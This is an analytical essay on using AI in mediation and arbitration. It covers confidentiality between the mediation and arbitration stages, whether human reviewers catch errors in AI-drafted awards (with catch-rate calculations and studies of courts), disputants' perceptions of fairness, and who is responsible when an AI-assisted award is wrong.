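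In the roofing dispute, the contract, invoices, messages and exchanged photographs would go directly to the arbitrator. Agreed facts need more care, because people concede things to keep talks moving. The homeowner might say "let's assume the tiles were fine" without meaning to give up the point. The software should therefore ask both sides to sign a separate list of facts they accept for the arbitration too. Under the Illinois act, the privilege doesn't cover an agreement that all the parties have signed, so the list could probably go to the arbitrator lawfully.

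The program should write a new summary for the arbitrator, since one written during the mediation may reflect what the parties said in private caucuses even if it doesn't quote them. The parties should be able to review and correct the new summary before the arbitrator receives it. Their consent may also matter legally if the summary contains an assessment. Hawaii's *Prohibited mediator reports* allows a mediator's report if the parties agree in writing, while the Illinois section has no general exception for consent.

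A **predicted outcome** can reveal confidential information by itself. Suppose the program predicts a settlement of $5,500 by taking the midpoint of the two parties' private limits. If the homeowner knows the method and her own limit of $6,000, she can work out that the roofer would take $5,000. A new mediator who wants a forecast can get one from the open file and keep it to herself. In the lease dispute, Myer Sankary kept ChatGPT's figure to himself, and the parties learned it only after they had signed, according to the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School.

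The platform should withhold settlement offers from the arbitrator at least until she has decided the claim. If legal costs depend on who refused a reasonable offer, the platform can release the offers then.

Emotional scores should not be in an arbitrator's file, because the homeowner's anger is not evidence about the roof. But a human mediator needs to know if a party has said that she is afraid. The software can tell the mediator to speak to her alone first, and can pass on what she said only if she agrees or the law requires it. If an arbitrator takes over, the arbitrator may need only an instruction to hold the hearing by video.

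The parties can avoid much of the repetition if each receives a copy of their own private conversation. The homeowner could then reuse her account of the leak and leave out her limit. She needs a clear warning first, because everything she submits will now count as evidence. The American Health Law Association's *Guidelines for Med-Arb and Arb-Med* require a neutral to serve in only one role at a time. Software should make the change of role just as clear, for example by opening a separate window for the arbitration. Otherwise, someone who has spent an hour typing to a friendly mediator may not realize that their next answer will go to the arbitrator.

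The program should also withhold the homeowner's admission about the branch from the arbitrator, even though it might show that the roofer deserves to be paid. The roofer can still ask at the hearing whether anything hit the roof, and if a neighbour photographed the branch, the picture does not become confidential just because the homeowner mentioned the branch in caucus. If the roofer never thinks to ask, the arbitrator may decide the case wrongly. But passing the admission on would not reliably prevent that, because a homeowner who expected the program to tell the arbitrator would probably have kept quiet about the branch.

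## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

An arbitrator who receives a clean file and a machine's draft still has to notice the draft's errors. The Quebec arbitrator signed an award that relied on nonexistent authorities, so a signature doesn't prove that anyone checked the award's sources.

### Automation bias, anchoring and sensible reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer with this bias may approve a finding that contradicts the evidence, for example that a roofer finished in March when his invoice shows May. She may also miss a problem because the program didn't flag it.

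Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later estimates, and it happens even without a machine. *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* found in experiments that arbitrators, like judges, are prone to it. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges with similar results. An arbitrator who would have awarded $4,000 on her own might read a draft that awards $6,500, find fault with it and cut the sum to $5,500. Her award is still $1,500 higher than it would have been without the draft. Telling reviewers to check more carefully may therefore reduce automation bias but do little about anchoring.

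If a program reads invoices more accurately than an arbitrator does, she should usually accept its reading. Her approval rate can't show whether she is relying on it sensibly, so a researcher also has to know what she does when its drafts are wrong and how she would have decided those cases alone.

### When review does more good than harm

Suppose a program gets 10 of 100 drafts wrong, and reviewers introduce errors into 2% of the 90 correct ones. That adds 1.8 errors on average, so review reduces errors overall only if reviewers catch more than 18% of the 10 wrong drafts. In general, if *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong and *f* is the share of correct drafts into which reviewers introduce errors, reviewers must catch more than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e* of the wrong drafts.

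| Drafts wrong before review | Catch rate needed if reviewers spoil 2% of sound drafts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | Impossible |

The required catch rate of 18% rises as the program improves. Once fewer than about 2% of drafts are wrong, these reviewers would add more errors than they remove, even if they caught every one. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so it undervalues a reviewer who prevents an $8,000 error but makes two awards wrong by $50 each. It also counts an error as caught only if the reviewer replaces it with the right answer.

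*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours. Full checking then saves time if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. An arbitrator on a flat fee has less reason to check, because she spends the 27 minutes while the losing party bears the consequences of an error.

### Law students checking debt judgments

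The closest test to a small civil claim comes from Los Angeles. When a defendant doesn't respond, a court can give the claimant a default judgment. Staff at the county's Superior Court review up to 30,000 such requests a year from debt collectors. Working without a machine's draft, they spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that it should have refused 4% outright, reduced the sum in 10% and required corrections in 32%. In a random sample, six requests had defects that should have stopped them, and the court had granted all six.

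The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each of seven requirements, such as whether the debt was still recent enough to sue on, and links to the supporting passage, highlighted in the original file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them up to ten minutes for each of 12 real cases. Only a randomly chosen group saw the assistant's recommendations. The researchers took the majority of three separate annotations of each case as the correct answers.

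| Who decides | Accuracy, averaged over the seven requirements |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88.4% |
| Assistant alone | 92.7% |
| Students with the assistant | 93.7% |

The students with the assistant were also about 26% faster. They reduced the judgment in 17 of the 18 cases where the collector had asked for too much, while the unassisted students did so in 11.

Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but scored only one percentage point higher than it did, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they corrected at least half of its errors, they must also have changed about 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At those rates, they needed to correct a little under 40% of its errors to match its score, so their review probably helped slightly.

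This is encouraging for a tribunal that wants to check unpaid invoices. It is weaker evidence about the roofing dispute, because each debt requirement has a definite answer in about 55 pages of documents, while no passage can be highlighted to show who caused a leak. The students also had a checklist, had more time than court staff get, and only had to stay alert for one session. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which should show whether reviewers keep checking after months of mostly good recommendations.

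### Judges with AI tools

The largest experiment on judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, roughly half the country's total, into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, with training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology, and the third got the course alone. A district with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

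Fewer appeals are reassuring but are a weak measure of how many errors the judges caught, because losing parties appeal only if they notice a mistake and can afford to contest it. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that about a fifth of prompts involved "substantial AI delegation", such as asking for the best decision or for legal reasoning with little input from the judge. After training, judges made fewer inappropriate requests. They asked more often for summaries and better wording, and less often about open legal questions whose answers are hard to verify. This shift may be more useful than teaching judges to catch errors, because it reduces the number of errors they have to catch.

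American judges have less practice at reviewing such drafts, or at least report less. In a survey of 112 federal judges, over 60% had used AI in their work but only 1.8% had used it to draft documents filed in a case, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Their staff may use it for drafting more often. Two judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that later turned out to contain errors, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

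Older field research concerns criminal courts, where software gives the judge a score for the risk of releasing a defendant. Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial that randomized which cases came with such advice. The advice did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and the algorithms alone would have done worse than the judge. One of the algorithms was a language model, and today's language models are much better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

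So judges don't automatically follow a machine, but the bail results probably understate how much a draft award would influence an arbitrator. A risk score is one number beside a file that the judge has to decide anyway, so ignoring it takes no effort, whereas an arbitrator who rejects a draft has to write another one.

### A hundred earlier experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, roughly as a reviewing arbitrator does.

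| Person with AI, compared with | Average difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

One set of experiments illustrates the last two rows. People were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the machine is wrong.

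Most of the tasks were choices between fixed options. When the task was to produce something open-ended, people and machines together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.19 standard deviations, though this difference could be due to chance. Revising an award involves both kinds of work, since the arbitrator chooses a winner and edits the reasons.

Later results are mixed. In the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, people who judged every statement with the program's help did slightly worse than the program alone. The Los Angeles students did at least as well as their program, which was better than they were on their own. The highlighted passages may explain the students' result. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, but many explanations only give reasons for an answer, whereas a link to the relevant page lets a reviewer check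 it.

If a current model already reads documents better than most arbitrators, these experiments suggest that human review might lower its accuracy. Supporters of review would then have to stop claiming that it makes awards more accurate, but they could still argue that the parties are entitled to a person's judgment.

### What the draft leaves out

A reviewer can find some errors, such as an invented case or a misquoted contract, by checking the draft against the record. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) calls these errors of commission. An error of omission, such as a missing precedent, is as hard to spot in a draft as in a summary, and the reviewer can find it only by redoing the work the program was supposed to save her.

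People miss even errors that appear in the text. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer cited nonexistent authorities without noticing, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. It also cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. If legal summaries resemble clinical ones, omissions are more than twice as common as hallucinations, and they are also the errors reviewers are least able to find.

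The Los Angeles assistant has a version of this problem. When it finds proof of the debtor's address in the file, a student can click on the quotation to check it, but when it finds none, she has to search the file herself or accept the result unchecked.

### Whether oversight rules make bad tools respectable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that the evidence is against their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks requiring oversight can do more harm than having no rule, because a requirement that people can't meet gives everyone false confidence, and agencies then adopt tools they could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

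Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review that evidence before the agency could adopt the tool. His argument hasn't had much effect on lawmakers. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a person in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on public-sector AI.

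The Los Angeles experiment weakens Green's claim about what people can do, at least for factual checks with good links to the evidence. But it supports his remedy, because the researchers tested the reviewers before the court relied on them. An arbitration provider could do the same. Until it does, its customers can't tell whether its reviewers catch errors, and a provider whose reviewers miss them has little reason to run the test.

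### Whether joint judging freezes the law

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that systems in which people and machines judge together can stop the law from developing. A reviewer who catches every departure from existing law could still contribute to this. Judges change the law gradually, as they meet new facts and as younger judges replace older ones. A program trained on past decisions repeats what earlier judges did, and once a court has built its procedures around the program, changing it takes money and political effort.

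Crootof doubts that human judges will correct outdated results, because designers expect the person to step in only for exceptions. If social attitudes change, the outdated result appears in every draft and no longer looks like an exception. Suppose a program always treats a homeowner's silence for 30 days after work is finished as acceptance of the work. An arbitrator who has seen this in 200 drafts may come to think it is the law. She may also have lost some of her own skill by then, and if she faces more criticism for departing from the program than for following it, she has another reason to sign the draft.

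Crootof was writing about software that was expensive to rebuild. A provider can now change a language model's behaviour by rewriting its instructions, and replaces the model every few months. That makes the law easier to update, but the provider's staff, rather than judges, do the updating. Crootof also acknowledges that a society may sometimes want a rule to be hard to change.

The Los Angeles project provides evidence both for and against Crootof's worry about the law's development. Worledge and colleagues concede that putting a court's requirements into software makes them harder to revise, and they have no full solution. Yet several judges there are considering a stricter approach to hearsay, which would make manual review slower. Software could make stricter rules practical for a court whose staff have only four minutes per file. Crootof's worry applies mainly to courts, since private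 arbitration contributes little to the law's development.

### Deciding before reading the draft

A tribunal that gets poor results from human review can change how reviewers work. The most direct remedy for anchoring is to ask the arbitrator for a provisional view before she sees the machine's output, as the AAA could do. She then loses much of the time the machine would have saved her, though a one-line answer takes less time than a full set of reasons.

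The accuracy figures from Los Angeles suggest what this would achieve. If a reviewer alone is right on 88 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the program is right on 93, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 17 questions, including about six of the seven the program got wrong. A careful second look at the disagreements could therefore remove most of the program's errors. If the reviewer simply kept her own first answer each time, she would end up with 12 errors instead of seven. Real errors are probably not independent, since a blurred invoice misleads people and programs alike, so the benefit would be smaller.

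### Testing the reviewers

A provider can measure reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many they find. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. With 100 planted errors, the provider would know the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. Twenty arbitrators could review that many in a year if each received five altered drafts. The provider would have to make sure no planted error reached a signed award.

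Planting errors may also make reviewers more careful. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer checked more lines when the researchers truthfully told it that more of the drafts were wrong. Arbitrators may not respond the same way, but they would at least know there were errors to find. The planted errors have to include omissions, such as a deleted issue, because a test made up only of wrong dates would reward proofreading.

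Minimum review times are easier to introduce but less useful. The students with the assistant spent about 37 seconds on each requirement, compared with about 49 for those without it, and were more accurate. A 49-second minimum would have removed the time saving without necessarily improving the review. The platform could instead require the arbitrator to open the exhibits behind each disputed finding. This fits the evidence from *Counting the Bandages*, where AI reviewers caught 32% of planted defects when they could look up one line, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine.

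The published rate at which reviewers change drafts can mislead even when it looks right. If 10% of drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer changes 10% of them, but a reviewer who changes 10% at random has the same rate and catches only about a tenth of the errors. Green notes that some regulators treat a reviewer's frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is in effect automated, which gives reviewers a reason to change correct drafts. Providers should still publish the rate, separating changes to the outcome or the sum from changes to wording, along with the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. A provider would need to explain why its arbitrators change one result in a thousand when independent checks find that one in twenty is wrong.

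### Second readers

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. In the example with 10 wrong drafts out of 100, a reviewer who catches half of them and spoils 2% of the sound ones leaves 6.8 errors. If a second reviewer with the same abilities independently reads every draft, and either may change it, about 6.1 errors remain, so doubling the work removes less than one more error.

It would take less work to have the second reviewer check only the changes that the first one wants to make, which means reading about seven files instead of 100. Five of those changes are right. If the second reviewer judges nine in ten correctly, 5.7 errors remain.

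Second readers, including software, also need to work without knowing the first reader's verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran 192,000 evaluations and found that a language model moves its rating towards an earlier score if its input includes that score. A program that checks an award should get the draft and the case file, but not a note that the arbitrator has approved the draft.

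Courts have good reason not to accept a second AI as the only check, but it could take over the tedious checking. The reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* was a stronger model than the one that wrote the drafts, and it found every planted defect when it could check enough lines. At three minutes per lookup, nine lookups on each of 100 drafts would take a person 45 hours. Software could check the citations, quotations and sums, leaving the arbitrator free to read the parties' submissions and look for anything the draft omits.

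The parties know their own case better than any second reader. A tribunal could send them the draft before the arbitrator signs it and give them three days to point out a missed issue or a misread document. The loser would be tempted to argue the whole case again, so the tribunal would need to enforce those limits. Review by the parties would not help most defendants in the Los Angeles files, where only about 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. If a tribunal can pay for careful human reading in only some of its cases, those with an absent defendant should come first.

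## What disputants accept as fair

A losing party may feel cheated even when the tribunal has caught nearly every error in its drafts. People who feel cheated are less likely to pay and more likely to appeal, so a designer needs to know what disputants will accept as fair as well as what is accurate.

### Why the procedure matters to the loser

Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. Tom Tyler and other psychologists have found that people judge it mainly by four things: whether they could tell their side of the story (voice), whether the authority treated them with respect, whether it was neutral, and whether they trust its motives. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, review this research and conclude that litigants who think a procedure was fair are more likely to accept the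 decision. If the homeowner believes the magistrate listened to her, the roofer is more likely to be paid without a second dispute over enforcement.

People value having a voice partly because it might change the result and partly because it shows that their view counts. The second reason can hold even when they have almost no influence. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, people who could give their opinion only after the decision had been made still rated the procedure as fairer than did people who could not give it at all. But the effect depends on feeling heard, and it disappears if people conclude that the exercise was a sham. Giving reasons for a decision has a similar effect. Losers want reasons more than winners do, and accept them more readily when they are specific and seem sincere.

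Disputants may doubt that a program has listened to them, even when it records every word they say. Several experiments have tested how much this doubt matters.

### A person or an algorithm

Chen and colleagues gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man, John, who loses his case. In one version, he is denied a refund in arbitration for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In the others, he is refused bail or gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how each factor had affected the result. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from one to seven. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

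| Change to the procedure | Effect on rating, three stories | Effect on rating, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is traceable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People rate algorithms as less fair than human decision-makers by between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, a modest but real difference. In the bail experiment, they rated an algorithm that offered both a hearing and traceable reasoning as no less fair than a person who offered neither, an effect Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". They still rated a human judge who offered both as fairer than an algorithm that did. Offsetting is therefore a better argument for replacing an arbitrator who decides on documents alone than for replacing a magistrate who hears the parties.

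A hearing probably helps less before an algorithm than before a person, although Chen and colleagues found no significant difference. In their first experiment, the hearing added 0.47 points with a person and 0.13 with an algorithm. In the second, it added 0.36 and 0.23. The combined gap, with more weight on the larger experiment, is about 0.17 points, just short of statistical significance. The machine hearing in the story was also rather bleak. John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm, whereas a current language model could ask him questions about the smudge.

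The type of case mattered more than who decided it. On average, participants rated the human arbitrator in the camera dispute 3.6 and an algorithm that sent John to prison 4.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may see private arbitration as less fair than a public court, but the stories differ in too many ways to be sure. In the camera story, the retailer's terms force John into arbitration. If people disliked that, an arbitration provider might gain more acceptance by asking for fresh consent after a dispute arises than by changing who writes the award.

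Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, looked at the type of case more directly. In their first experiment, with about 600 people, average trust was 6.64 for a human judge and 5.71 for an algorithmic one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Trust in the algorithm was lower still when the case was emotionally complicated, but technical complexity made no significant difference. This interaction between the type of judge and the type of case explained only about 1% of the variation in trust. Across two experiments with 1,822 people in total, participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, yet were more willing to go to court if the judge was human.

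This evidence suggests that a dispute about roof tiles suits a machine better than one about who looks after the children. But a designer can't always tell this from the subject, because the homeowner may care less about the $8,000 than about having been called a liar.

Most of these experiments concern adjudication. *Can Computers Be Fair?* (Sela, 2018) compared how disputants experienced software and human neutrals in online mediation and online arbitration. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite it among the evidence that acceptance depends on whether the neutral can impose the outcome. That would make sense, since a party who can refuse a proposal has less to fear from whatever produced it.

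### A person with an algorithm

Few real systems remove people altogether, so disputants' views of mixed procedures matter more. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested two kinds of mixed procedure. They gave 1,598 Americans short descriptions of how officials decide where to search people for weapons, which pupils to admit to a school and where to place refugees. Each participant saw one division of labour between people and machines, used in all three settings, and rated its fairness from one to seven without learning the outcome of any case.

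| Who analyses the case | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| An algorithm, and a person every time | 5.20 |
| A person only | 4.89 |
| An algorithm, and a person sometimes | 4.84 |
| An algorithm only, and no person can override it | 4.64 |

Participants thought the best procedure was one in which a person always did a full analysis alongside the algorithm. They also expected it to be the most accurate, which explains much of their preference for it. The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this expectation may be wrong.

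The third row is more surprising because participants rated a mostly automated process about as fair as one in which a person did all the work. They had read that the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", with the official doing a separate analysis only in some cases. The small difference in ratings was not statistically significant.

These decisions were made by officials about members of the public, so the results may not carry over to disputes between two parties. The participants were also paid online workers, 63% of them men and more than half under 35. Other studies of assisted decisions are at least compatible with the result. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study of 600 people by Ric Simmons, who found no difference in perceived fairness between bail decisions made with and without a computer program's help. They also cite a study of public employees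 by Rosanna Nagtegaal, in which a person working with an algorithm scored between a person alone and an algorithm alone, and not significantly below the person alone. Chen and colleagues, however, read Simmons as showing that people are sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms.

People also have views on which part of the work a machine should do. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked 269 people in Lithuania how much automation would produce the fairest verdict at each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. A fifth were legal professionals, and just over half had been to court in some role. For gathering information, 40% chose an intermediate level, where the computer finds and filters material and highlights what is relevant. At each later stage, only 17–21% chose that level, and a low level was the most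 common choice. Legal professionals wanted even less automation than other respondents for carrying out the decision.

Barysė and Sarel's survey shows a preference for more automation at the start of a case. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite it for the claim that people view AI more favourably than human decision-makers early in a case and less favourably later. The survey doesn't quite show that, because Barysė and Sarel never asked respondents to rate a human judge against a machine.

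"Low" automation also allowed the computer to do more than the word suggests. At the analysis stage, the computer could make predictions as long as a person interpreted the data. At the decision stage, the person and the computer both ranked the options, and the person's ranking took priority. Singapore's courts treat predicting judicial outcomes as off limits, so these respondents may be more comfortable with such predictions than the judges there. Or they may have chosen the word "low" without considering its definition carefully. The respondents were also a convenience sample, recruited through legal news, Facebook groups and personal contacts.

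### Whether better machines will close the gap

Chen and colleagues estimate that beliefs about accuracy explain 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27%, while feeling understood explains 12% and voice only 2%. These estimates make them optimistic, since evidence of good performance should win people over if they dislike robot judges mainly because they expect mistakes.

That inference depends on a strong assumption that Chen and colleagues acknowledge they can't test. Participants rated fairness, accuracy and thoroughness all within a few minutes, so someone who disliked the algorithm for any reason could have marked it down on everything. Participants had also read in the story that the decision-maker was highly accurate, but they still marked the algorithm down.

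Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, by contrast, found that participants rated an algorithm alone as less fair than a person alone, even though they expected the two to be about equally accurate. Adjusting for expected accuracy barely changed the gap in fairness ratings. So a tribunal that publishes low error rates may persuade people that its software is accurate but not that it is fair.

Whether people prefer a machine to a human also depends on who the human would be. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local police had too few Black officers. A subcontractor who thinks that arbitrators favour the large builders who keep hiring them might also prefer a program, though his preference may change when he learns who pays for it.

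The four experiments and surveys detailed above all presented an algorithm as a general idea, and most people in 2020 or 2021 had never had a conversation with one. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy note that much of the research predates advanced language models. They cite newer work in which lay people could tell a language model's legal advice from a lawyer's and still favoured the model's. In a study by Tessler and colleagues (2024), groups divided over a public issue preferred a model's statement of their common ground to one written by a trained person. In blind comparisons, people have also preferred GPT-4's mediation messages to those written by novices.

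These results suggest that old attitudes are a poor guide to how people will react to a current system. But advice or a well-written compromise is easier to like than a ruling that costs you $6,000. Empathy may narrow the difference. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe a study by Watamura and colleagues in which people trusted both human and AI judges more when they seemed empathetic, though the human judge seemed significantly more empathetic.

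### What professionals say

Surveys of arbitrators and lawyers are more recent, but they measure the views of people who run procedures, not those who have to live with the results. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (September 2026) reported on a survey that the association ran with Jus Mundi, a legal research company. Arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. Both organisations sell AI tools to this market, so they have an interest in showing that experience builds trust. The result is equally consistent with people using AI because they already trust it. Surveying the same people before and after they start using AI would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

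Another survey, reported in the Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, found much less enthusiasm. Among arbitrators explaining their reluctance to use AI, the most common first reaction was complete rejection, at 28%. Another 17% cited a lack of knowledge or comfort, and 15% cited ethical concerns or distrust.

Asia Business Daily's *91% of Arbitration Practitioners Plan to Use AI* reports that practitioners' main reason for using AI was to save time for parties and their representatives (54%), while only 26% mentioned protecting smaller participants. The main obstacle was the risk of errors and bias (51%). These figures are weak evidence of what the roofer would accept as fair, since he may be in his first arbitration and has no professional reputation to protect.

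### Imagined losses and real ones

The homeowner has spent weeks on her case, knows which of her points the decision ignored, and has a motive to blame the procedure, unlike someone who reads about John's camera for five minutes and has lost nothing. A machine is convenient to blame, so using one could reduce perceived fairness more in real disputes than among people who only read about one.

It could also be smaller, because the experiments didn't make people wait longer for a human judge. If a tribunal with delays like British Columbia's asked the homeowner to choose between a program's ruling next week and a magistrate's in nine months, her preference for the magistrate might be weaker.

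Real platforms have the data to settle some questions about what disputants accept as fair, and the EU-funded project on the vanishing third party, described by CORDIS, plans to study these platforms. It is useful to study parties' behaviour as well as their ratings, since a party can call a decision fair and still refuse to pay. But behaviour also needs careful interpretation, as eBay's spending figures showed.

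People can feel fairly treated when they weren't. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, argues that to be legitimate, a legal system needs both public acceptance and decisions that are correct by its own standards. The experiments measure only acceptance. Chen and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit the difference between perceived and actual fairness by holding long hearings that change nothing or giving losers comforting but false explanations.

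Language models make it easier for a procedure to seem fairer than it is. Study participants valued reasoning that anyone could trace and replicate, but a model can write a clear, courteous explanation that only seems traceable and replicable. It can also repeat the homeowner's complaint sympathetically and then rule on a summary that omits it, and she would probably still give the procedure a high score for voice.

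A tribunal could check whether losing parties accept good decisions more readily than bad ones. It would ask them to rate the fairness of the procedure, then have magistrates decide a sample of the same cases afresh. If people who wrongly lost rate the procedure as highly as people who rightly lost, the ratings are not evidence that the decisions are good, and the tribunal should stop citing them as evidence.

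### The human whose name is on the award

Adding occasional human analysis to an algorithm raised perceived fairness by 0.20 points in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study. That is a little over a third of the gain from having a person analyse every case, for far less work. Some of the increase may come from the person's power to override the algorithm, which the algorithm-only procedure lacked. Either way, providers have an uncomfortable incentive, because including a person who rarely changes anything could make awards more acceptable without making them more accurate.

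The evidence doesn't cover an official who signs every draft unread, because the official in the experiment did a proper analysis in some cases. An arbitrator in a hurry could still come close to signing everything unread, and the parties couldn't tell from the signature.

However, the participants knew how little the person did and still rated the procedure 4.84, well above the midpoint of four. Honest disclosure may therefore hurt providers less than they fear. Providers have a stronger temptation to describe occasional checking as full review, which participants rated 0.36 points higher. "Reviewed by an experienced arbitrator" can describe either, and a homeowner who reads it will probably assume full review.

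A disputant who accepts a decision because she had a hearing and received courteous reasons may stop accepting it if she later learns that the arbitrator spent ten minutes on her case. The hearing and the reasons may then look like a sham, and having a say does not make a decision seem fairer to people who think the process was a sham. The sellers in the 2002 South African case might never have suspected their arbitrator if he had told them at the start that his assistant would write the draft.

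Omer Er, a New York lawyer quoted in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), wants disclosure rules that parties cannot waive, covering the extent of the AI's involvement and the data behind it. He also wants the human arbitrator to edit the AI's work actively rather than passively endorse it. Disclosure would help to enforce active editing if it covered the arbitrator's work as well as the AI's. In the roofing dispute, the arbitrator could state in the award that software drafted it, that she read all the exhibits before seeing the draft, and that she reduced the sum from $6,500 to $5,000.

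Detailed disclosure might make some people reject sound decisions. A tribunal can measure this effect by randomly giving parties either a short or a detailed disclosure, both true, and comparing the share of losing parties who pay within 30 days. Detecting a fall in that share from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 decisions in each group, or roughly 16 months for a tribunal that makes as many final decisions as British Columbia's.

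## Who answers when responsibility changes hands

A homeowner who learns that software drafted her award and an arbitrator checked it still doesn't know what she can do if the award is wrong. Andrew Barton, who oversees the AI Arbitrator at the AAA, told lawyers writing on the legal news site Mondaq that a human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award".

Being responsible for a decision could mean having to explain it, correct it, pay for the harm it caused or face discipline for it. A procedure can provide any one of these without the others. A judge may write excellent reasons and owe the loser nothing, and a regulator may fine a software company while the bad award stands. If the homeowner has wrongly paid $5,000, she wants the result corrected or, failing that, her money back. She needs reasons mainly to understand what went wrong, and discipline mostly benefits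 future homeowners.

### The missing photographs

Suppose the homeowner files 12 photographs of water coming through her ceiling, and the program omits them from its summary, as could easily happen if it relies on finding text in images. The summary includes her complaint about a leak but no evidence for it. She is told to pay the roofer his full $8,000, although anyone who had looked at the photographs would have set the figure at $3,000.

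| Where the handover sits | Who could have noticed | Who is formally responsible | What she can prove | Her remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By stage | The magistrate, and the homeowner at the hearing | The magistrate | The photographs are in the file and the judgment ignores them | An appeal, if the rules allow one on this ground |
| By type of case | Nobody until the ruling arrives | The tribunal, but no individual | The same, but not why a machine got her case | An application to reopen the case or have a person decide it |
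| At a party's request | The homeowner, when she reads the assessment | Nobody, until a judge takes over | She doesn't need to prove anything | A full decision by a judge, if she asks in time |
| By review of a finished draft | The homeowner, when she reads the summary, and the arbitrator | The arbitrator | What the summary and award contain, but not what the arbitrator read | Correction of slips, or a court challenge on narrow grounds |

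A hearing before a magistrate gives her the best chance of stopping the error, because she can ask the magistrate to look at the photographs. If the magistrate still overlooks them, she can't find out whether the summary caused the mistake, but she hardly needs to, because her complaint is that the judgment ignores her evidence. Many small-claims systems allow appeals only on points of law, though, so she would have to argue, probably without a lawyer, that overlooking evidence is a legal error.

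Sorting by type of case makes the omission worse. If the sorting program relies on the same summary, it registers no evidence against the claim and assigns the case to the machine. Because of one mistake, her photographs are not considered and no magistrate hears her case, under a sorting rule set by officials who never saw her file.

The error is easiest to repair where a party can ask for a judge, because the judge starts again and nobody has to establish whose fault it was. But the party has to notice the error first. If the assessment gives only a figure, she may assume that the program took her photographs into account and gave them little weight.

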